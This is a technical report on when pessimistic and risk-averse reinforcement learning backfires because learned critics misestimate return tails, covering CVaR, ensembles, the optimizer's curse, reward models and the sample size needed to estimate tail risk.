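# When pessimism backfires because learned critics misestimate the tails

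## What do pessimistic methods optimise, and when do they count as backfiring?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Most methods look for the behaviour with the highest average reward. Risk-averse and pessimistic methods accept a lower average in exchange for protection against bad outcomes, and researchers propose them for work such as driving, robotic surgery and finance. The agent has to estimate from limited experience how bad an outcome will be, and some errors in that estimate make a cautious agent's bad runs worse than those of an agent that ignores risk.

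*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) gives an agent a choice between a short, risky route and a long, safer one in a small maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses one point, up to a limit of 32. On the short route, a guard demands a payment in one run out of five. The long route avoids the guard. Payments follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 32 points, so most are moderate and a few are very large. Averaged over all runs on the short route, the agent pays the guard 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points, which is less than it would lose through the detour's extra steps, so the short route has the better average return. But its bad runs are much worse. In the worst 5% of runs, the payment is at least 44 points and averages about 76.

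The agent observes only its own position and has to learn everything else, including these numbers, from its runs. After twenty crossings of the zone, there is a 36 per cent chance that it has never met a penalty of 44 points or more. In that case, its record makes the short route look far safer than it is.

### Return, critic and lower tail

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation, and the return is the total reward from one run of the policy. A critic is a learned model that predicts the return after an action. An ordinary critic predicts only the average return, while a distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of returns, including the lower tail, which is the worst few per cent. An agent is risk-neutral if it chooses actions by estimated average return alone, and risk-averse if it gives bad outcomes extra weight.

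The usual measure of the lower tail is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It builds on the quantile: the 20 per cent quantile is the smallest return such that at least 20 per cent of runs come out at or below it. CVaR at 20 per cent is the average return within that worst fifth of runs. (Finance applies the same measure to losses and also calls it expected shortfall.)

Suppose ten runs of the short route return 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, −18 and −34. Their average is 3. The worst fifth is the last two runs, so the 20 per cent quantile is −18 and the CVaR is (−18 − 34) / 2 = −26. Ten runs of the long route return 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 and −4, with an average of 1.5 and a CVaR of −2. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore takes the long route, although a risk-neutral agent would take the short one.

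The agents that Greenberg and colleagues trained showed the same trade-off at the 5 per cent level. Risk-neutral training settled on the short route, with an average of 4 and a CVaR of −63. Their own risk-averse algorithm learned the long route, which lowered the average to 2 but raised the CVaR to −7.

### Bad luck, ignorance and missing data

The word "pessimism" covers at least three practices, and each can go wrong without the others.

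CVaR puts weight on bad luck. The agent maximises

CVaR(R; α) = E[R | R ≤ q(α)],

where R is the return, q(α) is its quantile at level α, and E stands for the average. Bad luck remains even when the agent knows the odds perfectly. After a million crossings an agent would know the guard's habits almost exactly, and it would still avoid the short route.

A lower confidence bound makes a deduction for the agent's own ignorance. The agent trains an ensemble, that is, several models for the same prediction, and treats their disagreement as a sign that the data have not settled the answer. It then rates each action a by

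L(a) = m(a) − k · s(a),

where m(a) is the mean of the ensemble's predictions, s(a) is their standard deviation, and k sets the size of the allowance. Many algorithms skip the formula and take the lowest prediction in the ensemble. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, showed that this comes to nearly the same thing. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, their approximation puts the lowest of two critics about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten about 1.6.

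An example from *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) shows why such a deduction can help. An agent compares actions by their average reward in a fixed record. If single rewards scatter around their true mean with a standard deviation of one point, an estimate from one try is typically off by about a point, and an estimate from a hundred tries by about a tenth of a point. The action with the highest average is therefore often one with a single lucky try, an instance of what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Suppose such an action scored 1.5 on its only try, while a rival averaged 1.0 over a hundred. Subtracting two standard errors leaves −0.5 for the first and 0.8 for the second, so the agent chooses the rival.

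Jin and colleagues proved that pessimism works if, with high probability, the allowance is at least as large as the actual error for every situation and action at once. An ensemble doesn't guarantee this, because its members can all make the same mistake (a shared error), which makes s(a) small where it should be large. Increasing k doesn't fix the problem. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2022) shows that as the penalty grows without limit, the agent ignores reward and seeks only the lowest estimated uncertainty. If that estimate is too low for some actions by accident, the agent favours those actions, and the paper calls the resulting policy unsafe.

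Conservative offline learning penalises actions that are missing from the data. In offline reinforcement learning the agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records, without trying anything out. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why ordinary training fails there. The critic learns from the actions in the data, but the policy moves towards whatever the critic rates highest, and this may be an unfamiliar action with a rating that is too high by mistake. An agent that could act would try it and find out. An offline agent never does. Their method adds a penalty to the critic's training loss:

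c · (average rating of the actions the policy favours − average rating of the actions in the data),

where c sets the strength. Training then pushes down the ratings of unfamiliar actions that look good.

This formula doesn't include an estimate of uncertainty. According to Brandfonbrener and colleagues, its implied penalty for an action is π/β − 1, where π is the probability that the learned policy takes the action and β is the probability that the policy that collected the data took it. The penalty is therefore zero for a risky action that both policies take equally often, but it can be large for a safe action that is rare in the data.

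### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians call uncertainty from chance, such as whether the guard is there today, aleatoric. They call uncertainty from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how often the guard comes, epistemic. More data reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which is how *JUCAL* (2026) distinguishes them. A lower confidence bound therefore approaches the plain average as data accumulate, so an agent that uses only such a bound will, with enough experience, walk through the guarded zone.

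The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the names suggest. A coin toss is normally treated as chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the classification depends on the model in use. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) go further and call existing discussions incoherent, partly because researchers use "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities. The rough distinction is enough here, as long as we identify which kind of uncertainty each method's penalty responds to.

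Some methods respond to both limited data and variable outcomes. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, trained an ensemble of models of the environment and applied CVaR to the pooled predictions. In their one-step illustration, the action with the highest estimated average lay outside the data. Among the actions inside the data, the one with the best average had more variable outcomes, so CVaR favoured another of them.

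They also derived how the two kinds of uncertainty combine. If both follow normal distributions, and an action's value rises one for one with its outcome, CVaR at 10 per cent lies below the average by about

1.75 · √(chance² + ignorance²),

with each kind measured as a standard deviation. For chance of 3 points and ignorance of 4, the deduction is 8.8 points. If the ensemble members agree by mistake, so that measured ignorance is zero, the deduction falls to 5.3 and the action looks 3.5 points safer than it should.

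The ignorance term matters most early in training. *RACER* (2024), which describes a method for teaching robots to drive fast, attributes catastrophic failures mainly to ignorance during training and mainly to chance once the policy has settled.

### Reward models

In language model training, a reward model serves as the critic. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train the reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this sequence as a three-part system.

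A reward model replaces the reward itself, while a critic predicts future rewards. This difference disappears if we treat a whole answer as one action and its score as the return, so ensembles and lower bounds also apply directly to reward models. The lower tail then contains the answers with the worst true quality, regardless of their scores.

### When pessimism counts as backfiring

A pessimistic or risk-averse method backfires if the option it chooses has a worse true lower tail than the risk-neutral choice. Such a case is a reversal:

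true CVaR of the pessimistic choice < true CVaR of the risk-neutral choice,

with the same level α on both sides. "True" refers to what happens when the policies run, and not to what the critic predicts.

Losing average reward through caution does not count as a reversal. The maze is an extreme example. A standard CVaR algorithm learned to avoid the guard but never learned the long route, so its agent stayed away from the target and lost the full 32 points in Greenberg and colleagues' test runs. Its average and its CVaR were both −32. This policy is useless for getting through the maze, and the long route would have improved both figures. It is still overcaution rather than a reversal, because the agent's bad runs were much milder than those of the risk-neutral agent, whose CVaR was −63.

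The same algorithm did produce a reversal in a driving game where a car has to follow an erratic leader without hitting it: its CVaR at 1 per cent was worse than that of risk-neutral training. This shows that reversals occur, but it is little evidence about critics, since the algorithm does not use one. It learns directly from the worst four runs (1 per cent) of each batch of 400, and according to the paper it failed to learn a reasonable policy.

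A fair comparison also needs the right baseline, and the cleanest one is the same learner with its risk aversion switched off. In a simulated HIV treatment task, Rigter and colleagues measured a CVaR at 10 per cent of 0.5 for ORAAC and 26.7 for CODAC, two earlier risk-averse offline algorithms, and 52.5 for RAMBO, which maximises the average. Risk aversion may not explain this gap, because RAMBO is itself pessimistic about missing data and differs from the other two in much else. Rigter and colleagues also tested their own method with and without risk aversion in a currency-trading task. There, risk aversion worked as intended, raising the CVaR from 31.4 to 64.0 while lowering the average from 99.7 to 78.8.

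Most research on offline methods aims to improve average return, so much of its evidence cannot show whether pessimism backfires. A fall in the average can reveal overcaution but not a reversal.

An error in the critic matters only if it changes which option is chosen, and an equal error on every option never does. In the ten-run example, the true CVaRs are −26 and −2. A critic that overrates both by 20 points puts them at −6 and 18, so the long route is still chosen. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out the standard formula for reward models, in which the predicted chance that people prefer one answer to another also depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score therefore leaves the predictions unchanged.

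Errors that differ between options can change the choice, but they do not always cause a reversal. If the critic's training data never included the guard, the short route appears to have both the better average and the better tail. The risk-neutral and risk-averse agents both take it and have the same bad runs, so risk aversion does not help, but it does not make anything worse.

A reversal requires the critic to mislead the risk-averse agent in particular. For example, if every run of the long route earns three more points, its average is 4.5 and its CVaR is 1. The long route is then better on both measures, and a risk-neutral agent takes it. Suppose the critic predicts both averages and the long route's spread correctly, but predicts a return of exactly 3 for every run of the short route. It then estimates the short route's CVaR as 3, which is higher than the long route's 1, so the risk-averse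 agent takes the short route and gets a true CVaR of −26. If the critic had missed the spread on both routes, it would have estimated CVaRs of 3 for the short route and 4.5 for the long one, and the risk-averse agent would have taken the long route.

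## Why is the option that looks safest usually riskier than it looks?

In the last version of the route example, the risk-averse agent went wrong because its critic had missed the spread of one route but not of the other. Random error in the tail estimates can also cause a reversal, even if it is as likely to make an option look worse as better. Such error makes the option with the best estimated tail look safer than it is. If the estimates are noisy enough, an agent that ignored them would get a better tail on average.

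### The optimizer's curse

The effect is easiest to see with averages. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider an analyst who estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Suppose there are three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are unbiased, so their errors average zero, and they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, but the recommended option delivers 0. Smith and Winkler call this average shortfall the expected disappointment. It grows with the number of options, because a longer list is more likely to contain a large overestimate. It is 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four, and 1.54 for ten.

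Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers unequal options too. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value, c for the option with the highest estimate and b for the option that is truly best. Then

V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(c) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The left step holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the right step holds because no option has a higher estimate than c. The last expression averages zero because the estimates are unbiased and b does not depend on them, so the average disappointment cannot be negative. The errors need not be normal or independent.

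Disappointment is greatest when the three options are equally good, because there is no true difference for the estimates to reveal. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but a mistake in the simulation made the disappointment look too small. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises it from 0.22 to 0.54 for a spacing of one standard deviation, and from 0.05 to 0.21 for a spacing of two. The analyst picks the best option 73% of the time at the smaller spacing and 92% at the larger. Disappointment still shrinks as the options move apart, but more slowly than the original figures suggested.

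It also shrinks if the errors of different options move together. Take two equal options whose estimates are each one point too high or one point too low, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high in 75% of cases, and the higher estimate overshoots by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points on average. If both errors always have the same sign, the average overshoot is zero. (The shared error of an ensemble is a different matter, because it concerns a single option.)

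The analyst's choice was still as good as any other, because the three options were equal. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) also locates the curse in the over-optimistic estimate, not in the decision. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the two using regret, which is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one. Regret depends only on which option the analyst picks. Whether a reversal occurs also depends on the pick, so the curse alone does not produce one.

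### Estimated tails and safety limits

Ben-Haim's proof applies to any quantity the analyst estimates without bias. If V is an estimated CVaR and μ the true one, the option with the best estimated CVaR will on average have a worse true CVaR than its estimate. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) deals with the same problem for entropic risk, a measure that weights larger losses exponentially more.

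Tail estimates are often biased even before selection. *Assessing solution quality in risk-averse stochastic programs* (2024) proves that, for a family of risk measures, estimates from a sample understate the risk on average, even for a single option fixed in advance. Choosing the option that looks safest then adds to this understatement.

An agent can suffer from the curse without ranking actions, for example if it runs a proposed action only when the estimated CVaR clears a safety limit. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) calculate a similar case for language-model systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. If we apply their calculation to a safety limit, an action whose true CVaR is one standard error below the limit passes only if its estimate is more than one standard error too high, which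 happens about 16% of the time. When it passes, its estimate is on average 1.53 standard errors too high.

Reducing estimation error improves selection, but with a fixed limit, the average true value of the accepted options may not show it. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, prove that when the share of options selected is fixed, scaling down the error never makes the selected group worse, for any joint distribution of error and true value. With a fixed limit, the number of accepted options also changes, and more noise can raise their average true value even as the loss from selection mistakes grows. If errors are normal and independent of the true values, this can happen only when more than about 80% of options truly clear the limit. The average tail of the accepted actions is therefore a poor test of a safety filter.

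### When the mean is the better guide to the tail

Whether the tail-based choice is worse than the risk-neutral one depends on how well each estimate tracks the true tail. The following calculation is original to this report.

An agent has n options. Across them, the true means and the true CVaRs follow a joint normal distribution with standard deviations σ_M and σ_T and correlation ρ. A positive ρ means that options with good averages tend to have good tails too. The critic estimates both quantities with independent normal errors, whose standard deviations are s_M and s_T. The correlations between estimates and true values are then

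r_M = σ_M / √(σ_M² + s_M²) and r_T = σ_T / √(σ_T² + s_T²).

Each is 1 for a perfect estimate and approaches 0 as the error grows. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) uses the same formula for companies that rank business proposals by estimated value.

Let κ be the average of the highest of n standard normal draws, which is 1.54 for ten options. The best estimated tail lies κ · √(σ_T² + s_T²) above the average option. Only a fraction r_T² of that lead is real, and the rest is lucky error. Multiplying the two gives the true tail of the tail-based pick, relative to the average option:

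κ · r_T · σ_T.

An agent that picks by estimated mean gets an option whose true mean is κ · r_M · σ_M above average, by the same argument. For each unit of true mean, the true tail rises by ρ · σ_T / σ_M on average. The true tail of the mean-based pick is therefore

κ · ρ · r_M · σ_T above average.

The factors κ and σ_T appear in both results and cancel. Choosing by the estimated mean gives the better true tail, on average over many such decisions, exactly when

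ρ · r_M > r_T.

In an example with ten options, σ_M and σ_T are both 1, ρ is 0.7, and the error is 0.5 for the mean and 2 for the tail. This gives r_M = 0.894 and r_T = 0.447. The condition holds because its left side, 0.7 × 0.894 = 0.626, is greater than 0.447. The true tail is about 0.96 above average for the mean-based pick but only about 0.69 above average for the tail-based pick, which the critic estimates at 3.44.

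With everything else unchanged, the size of the tail error has the following effect.

| Tail error | Tail-based pick: estimated tail | Tail-based pick: true tail | Mean-based pick: true tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| 1.25 | 2.46 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 6.34 | 0.37 | 0.96 |

The break-even point is a tail error of about 1.25. As the error grows, the tail-based pick looks safer and becomes riskier.

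Checking the decision with the same critic would mislead the developer. The mean-based pick was not chosen for its tail estimate, so that estimate is right on average, at 0.96. A developer who compared it with the estimate of 3.44 for the tail-based pick would conclude that risk aversion had improved the tail by about 2.5, when it had made it about 0.3 worse. Both the apparent improvement and the actual loss grow with more options. With a hundred, the true tails are 1.57 for the mean-based pick and 1.12 for the tail-based one, but the critic's estimate for the tail-based pick is 5.61.

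The condition also rules out a reversal when ρ is zero or negative, because even a very noisy tail estimate is then a better guide to the tail than the mean is. In the maze with the guard, which is such a case, random error makes risk-averse methods less useful but not, on average, harmful. Since ρ is at most 1, a reversal also requires r_T to be smaller than r_M, meaning that the tail estimate must be less reliable than the estimate of the mean. That is a realistic worry, because a CVaR estimate relies on the few worst runs while a mean uses all of them.

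A positive ρ is plausible when many of the options are bad. A driving policy that often crashes has a poor average and a poor tail, so the average helps identify it. Once an agent has discarded such policies, the remaining ones are more likely to trade average against tail, and ρ among them may be much lower. The relevant correlation is the one among the options the agent actually chooses between.

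Animal and plant breeders have long used the same algebra, because they can sometimes improve a trait faster by selecting on a different trait that they can measure more precisely. Walsh (2018) shows in *Lecture 6* that, when selection is equally strict, this is faster if the genetic correlation times the accuracy of the substitute exceeds the accuracy of the direct measurement. Accuracy here is the square root of heritability and corresponds to r_M and r_T. Such cases are not rare. *Efficiency of multi-trait, indirect, and trait-assisted genomic selection*, a study of sorghum, reports figures which imply that four of six substitute traits would be about 30 to 55% more accurate than measuring the target trait itself. The other two, which had a low genetic correlation with the target, would be less accurate.

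### Does it help to shrink the estimates?

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, which is a belief about the true values held before seeing the estimate. With normal values and errors, this amounts to pulling the estimate towards the prior average:

corrected tail = average + r_T² · (estimated tail − average).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the same formula for a reward model whose score equals the true reward plus independent noise.

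In the ten-option example r_T² is 0.2, so the estimate of 3.44 becomes 0.69, which is correct on average. But the formula multiplies every option's lead or lag by the same 0.2, so the order of the options doesn't change and the agent picks the same one. The mean-based pick is still better, at 0.96.

Two papers on other kinds of choice, neither of which measured tails, find that a better estimate of the winner's value need not lead to a better winner. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the raw scores of the winning rewrites overstated their advantage by 5.0 percentage points when the test had sixteen items, and shrinking the scores brought the average estimate to within 0.6 points of the truth. Yet in a preregistered comparison, an acceptance rule based on the shrunken estimates did no better over whole runs than keeping whatever scored best. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two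 treatments and recommend using the uncorrected estimates to minimise regret whenever the treatments differ at all.

Correcting the estimates does matter when the agent has a fallback. Suppose it can hand control to a human driver, and the tail of doing so is reliably known to be 1.0 above the average option's. The option that looks safest beats this with its raw estimate of 3.44 but not with its corrected estimate of 0.69, so an agent using the corrected estimate hands over control. Shrinking changes the decision because the fallback's estimate is reliable and the others are not.

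A commenter under the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the same effect with boxes of gold coins. The first box is labeled 50, with practically no error. Nine other boxes have labels from 36 to 60, and the error in each is the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, which has a standard deviation of about 8. The box labeled 60 looks best, but all nine hold 45 coins.

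Suppose the prior is that boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Then r² for the noisy boxes is 25 / (25 + 66.5) = 0.27, and the estimate of 60 shrinks to about 49, so the first box wins, as it should. With a prior standard deviation of 10, however, the estimate shrinks only to 54 and the noisy box still wins. The correction therefore depends on having a good prior. Ben-Haim asks where an analyst would get these probabilities, and *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian results may be especially sensitive to the prior after selection.

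Shrinking and a lower confidence bound both mark down an uncertain option that looks good, but they treat one that looks bad differently. With the narrower prior, shrinking raises the box marked 36 to about 42.5, whereas a lower confidence bound would push it below 36.

Using different priors for different options can also change their ranking. An engineer who knows that one type of manoeuvre has a worse tail than another can pull the estimates for each type towards a different average.

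### Using both estimates

A Bayesian agent would not rely on the tail estimate alone. If ρ is positive, the estimated mean also carries information about the true tail, and the best prediction uses both. Breeders call such a weighted score a selection index, and *GplusE*, a paper on crop breeding, gives the general formula for the weights. In the ten-option example they come out as

predicted tail = 0.49 · estimated mean + 0.13 · estimated tail,

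with everything measured from the average option. The option with the highest score has a true tail about 1.06 above average, compared with 0.96 for the mean alone and 0.69 for the tail estimate alone. The score itself also averages 1.06, so the agent gets what it expects.

The best weighting cannot do worse than either estimate alone, because it could always give the other one a weight of zero. To see that it does better, write a for ρ · r_M and b for r_T. These are the correlations of the two estimates with the true tail. The squared correlation of the combined score is

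R² = a² + b² · (1 − a²)² / (1 − a²b²).

The second term is the gain over using the mean alone. It is positive whenever the tail estimate has any value (b > 0) and the mean does not predict the tail perfectly (a < 1). The formula is symmetrical in a and b, so using both also improves on the tail estimate alone whenever a > 0 and b < 1. In the example, R² is 0.47 using both, against 0.39 for the mean alone and 0.20 for the tail estimate alone.

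A noisy tail estimate is therefore worth keeping at a lower weight. But the gain depends on the two estimates having independent errors, and a distributional critic computes its mean and its CVaR from the same predicted distribution. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the combined score in the example would do almost exactly as well as the mean alone, at 0.96. The condition for a reversal would not change, because it compares agents that each use only one of the estimates. The agent also needs to know ρ and the sizes of the errors to set the weights, and the guarantee no longer holds if it gets these values wrong.

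### Systematic errors and rare large ones

So far we have assumed that the critic's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the true tails. A learned critic's errors can easily be related to the true tails. If the training data contain few disasters, the critic overrates the tails of dangerous options most, and every option looks closer to the average than it is.

Suppose the critic's estimates show only half of the true differences between tails and have a random error of 1. Doubling the estimates would restore the true differences and raise the random error to 2 without changing the ranking. This critic therefore picks the same options as the unbiased one with an error of 2, and the mean-based pick is again better. But the estimate for its top-ranked option is now 1.72 instead of 3.44, so the problem is harder to notice. If the estimates showed none of the differences, the critic's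 choice would be no better than random, and if they rated dangerous options as safer than safe ones, it would be worse. More data of the same kind would reduce the random error but not the systematic error.

The number of options did not affect which pick was better when errors were normal, but it can when errors are rare and large. Suppose the critic estimates every tail exactly, except that each estimate has a one in forty chance of being 20 units too high. With ten options, there is a 22% chance that at least one has such an error and wins because of it. The tail-based pick still has a true tail about 1.21 above average, compared with 0.96 for the mean-based pick. With a hundred options, the chance of such an error rises to 92%, and the tail-based pick falls to about 0.80 while the mean-based pick rises to 1.57.

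Shrinking every estimate by the same factor does not help with such errors, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A prior that accounts for the errors helps because it can change the ranking, even though all the estimates are equally reliable beforehand. For example, an agent that knows some estimates are 20 too high would read an estimated tail of 20.5 as a true tail of 0.5, and would prefer an option estimated at 2.

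The simple formula for reliability is also less accurate when the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are frequent. In Hu and Tang's runs, a few rewrites were catastrophic, so the true effects were far from normally distributed. The normal model overstated the share of a winner's measured lead that was real. Its predictions of that share were off by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.034 for a version that used the observed distribution of effects.

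*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) examines what happens as selection becomes ever stricter. The winners' average true value keeps rising if the error is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are very rare, and independent of the true value. Without independence, it can stop rising even if the errors average zero for every option. In one counterexample, the true values are standard normal, and only options within one unit of the average have errors, which are normal with a variance of 4. Under very strict selection, nearly all the winners are middling options with lucky errors, so their average true value cannot rise much above 1.

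Reward models seem to have errors of this kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that if independent normal noise were the only problem, the true reward would always rise with the learned one, but in the paper's experiments it did not always rise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* found that reward model scores are light-tailed, and attributes the discrepancy to a dependence between error and true quality.

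## How much data does a tail estimate need?

Choosing by the estimated tail backfires when that estimate is much noisier than the estimate of the mean. If the agent has a record of independent runs for each option, standard statistics gives the size of both errors. For normally distributed returns, estimating CVaR at 5% takes about 6 times as many runs as estimating the mean to the same accuracy, and CVaR at 1% takes about 21 times as many. Heavier tails raise both figures, and tail estimates are also too optimistic on average.

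### The error of a CVaR estimate

The usual way to estimate CVaR from n runs is to sort the returns and average the worst αn of them. With 200 runs and a level of 5%, these are the ten worst. In a large sample, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[Var(R | R ≤ q) + (1 − α) · (q − C)²] / (αn),

where q is the true quantile, C is the true CVaR, and Var(R | R ≤ q) is the variance of the returns within the tail. Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, developed a simple large-sample formula for actuaries and reported that it also works well in finite samples. El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2011), in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*, proved that the estimate's error is approximately normal in large samples. Their expression for its variance expands to the one above.

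The tail variance appears because the estimate is an average of αn scattered returns. The other term appears because the number of very bad runs in a sample varies by chance. In a sample of 200 runs, the number below the true 5% quantile averages ten, with a standard deviation of about three. If only six fall below it, the worst ten include four milder runs, and the tail looks better than it is.

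Suppose returns are normal with a standard deviation of one point. At the 5% level, the quantile lies 1.64 points below the mean and the CVaR 2.06 points below it, and the variance within the tail is 0.138. The variance of the estimate is then

(0.138 + 0.95 × 0.418²) / (0.05n) = 6.1/n,

while the variance of the sample mean is 1/n. One might have expected a factor of 20, since only one run in twenty counts, but the returns in the tail of a normal distribution lie close together. At 1% the same calculation gives 21/n.

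The standard error of the CVaR estimate is therefore 2.5 times that of the mean at the 5% level and 4.6 times at the 1% level. The ten-option example, in which the mean-based choice had the better tail, used a ratio of four, which normal returns produce at a level between 1% and 2%.

The guard's payments in the maze have a heavier tail. Suppose nothing else varies on the short route. In the worst 5% of runs, the part of the payment above 44 points again follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 32. The distance from the quantile to CVaR and the standard deviation within the tail are therefore both 32 points. The formula gives a variance of about 39,900/n for the CVaR estimate, compared with 369/n for the mean, so CVaR needs about 108 times as much data.

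After 400 runs, the standard error is about 1 point for the mean and 10 points for the CVaR. The CVaR estimate is accurate enough to choose between the routes, because the CVaRs that Greenberg and colleagues measured for them differ by 56 points, but it would not be if they differed by 5. The amount of data an agent needs depends on the shape of the tail and on how close its options' CVaRs are.

### Heavier tails

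In many financial series, the chance of a loss larger than x falls roughly as x to the power −ν when x is large. The exponent ν is called the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. Danielsson and Zhou (2015), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, derived the relative variance of the CVaR estimate for such tails, which is approximately

2(ν − 1) / [ν² · (ν − 2) · k],

where k = αn is the number of runs in the tail. It grows without limit as ν falls towards 2. The table shows how many runs the formula requires for a standard error of 10% of the CVaR.

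| Tail index | Runs in the tail | All runs, level 5% | All runs, level 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 210 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 44 | 890 | 4,400 |
| 2.5 | 96 | 1,900 | 9,600 |
| 2.1 | 500 | 10,000 | 50,000 |

The smaller numbers are only rough, because the formula describes large samples. In Danielsson and Zhou's simulations, the estimates needed about 50 years of daily observations before they behaved as the large-sample theory predicts. With 500 observations or fewer, the uncertainty was so great that Danielsson and Zhou hesitate to recommend the forecasts for important decisions. The errors were also lopsided, and the upper 99% confidence bound on the loss was a multiple of the forecast. A standard error alone therefore understates how bad the tail could be.

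When the tail index is 2 or below, the variance of returns is usually infinite. The CVaR still exists if the index is above 1, but Necir et al. (2010) point out that the usual normal approximation for its estimate assumes a finite variance. In this case, an agent can compute a CVaR and a standard error from its record of returns, but the standard error has no sound basis.

Yamai and Yoshiba (2002) found that expected shortfall needs a larger sample to estimate than value-at-risk, the finance name for a quantile of losses. According to Danielsson and Zhou's formulas, expected shortfall needs four times as much data when the tail index is 3 and both measures use the same level. But a quantile needs less data because it ignores how bad the worst runs are. The 5% quantile of the guard's payments would stay at 44 points even if every larger payment were ten times as large.

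### Why the estimate is too optimistic

The CVaR estimate is also biased. To see why, write the true CVaR as the solution of a maximisation problem:

C = max over c of { c − E[max(c − R, 0)] / α }.

The best cutoff c is the quantile q. The sample estimate solves the same problem with the average over the recorded runs in place of E. With the cutoff fixed at the true q, the result would be right on average. But the estimator uses whichever cutoff gives the highest value on the sample, which is never lower than the sample value at q. The estimated CVaR is therefore too high on average, so the option looks too safe. This is a small optimizer's curse within a single estimate, because the cutoff is chosen and evaluated on the same data.

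For a single option with normal returns, the bias is modest. With 20 runs and a level of 5%, the estimate is the worst run's return, which averages 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, while the true CVaR is 2.06 below. With 100 runs, the bias is under 0.05 standard deviations, much less than the standard error of about 0.25.

Entropic risk can have a much larger bias. For a loss L and a degree of risk aversion γ, it is defined as

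(1/γ) · log E[exp(γL)].

The entropic risk, (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)], approaches the average loss as γ approaches zero, and gives large losses more weight as γ grows. It is estimated by replacing E[exp(γL)] with the average of exp(γL) over the recorded losses. That average is unbiased, but its logarithm is not. Suppose γ is 1 and two equally likely samples give averages of 2 and 6, so the true value is 4. The logarithms of 2 and 6 are 0.69 and 1.79, which average 1.24, while the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The logarithm flattens as its argument grows, so an overestimate raises it less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. By Jensen's inequality, the estimated risk is therefore too low on average whenever losses vary.

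Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization with an application*, show the size of the effect with an insurer that sets a premium. The lowest premium it should accept equals the entropic risk of the loss. Losses follow a gamma distribution with shape 10 and scale 0.24, which has a mean of 2.4 and a moderate right tail. The correct premium is

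−(10/γ) · log(1 − 0.24γ),

or 2.74 for γ = 1 and 3.27 for γ = 2. Sadana and colleagues drew 10,000 records for each of four sizes, from 50 losses to 500, and estimated the premium from each record. The more risk-averse the insurer, the more it underestimated the premium, and the shortfall was still significant with 500 losses.

Raising γ makes an insurer more cautious, but it also makes the estimate less reliable, because the estimate then depends on rarer losses. With γ = 1, half of E[exp(γL)] comes from nearly a fifth of all losses. With γ = 2, half comes from the worst 1.1%, and a record of 50 losses has a 57% chance of containing none of these.

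### Correcting the bias

A common remedy is the bootstrap, which treats the record as the whole population. The statistician draws many new samples from the record, computes the estimate on each, and measures how far these estimates fall short of the value for the full record. Adding this shortfall to the original estimate should cancel the bias. Earlier researchers applied the method to CVaR, but it tends to correct too little because no new sample can contain a loss larger than the largest in the record.

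Sadana and colleagues instead draw the new samples from a fitted mixture of normal distributions, whose entropic risk has an exact formula. They generate many artificial records of the same size as the real one and, for each, subtract the estimated risk from the mixture's exact risk. The median of these differences is the correction.

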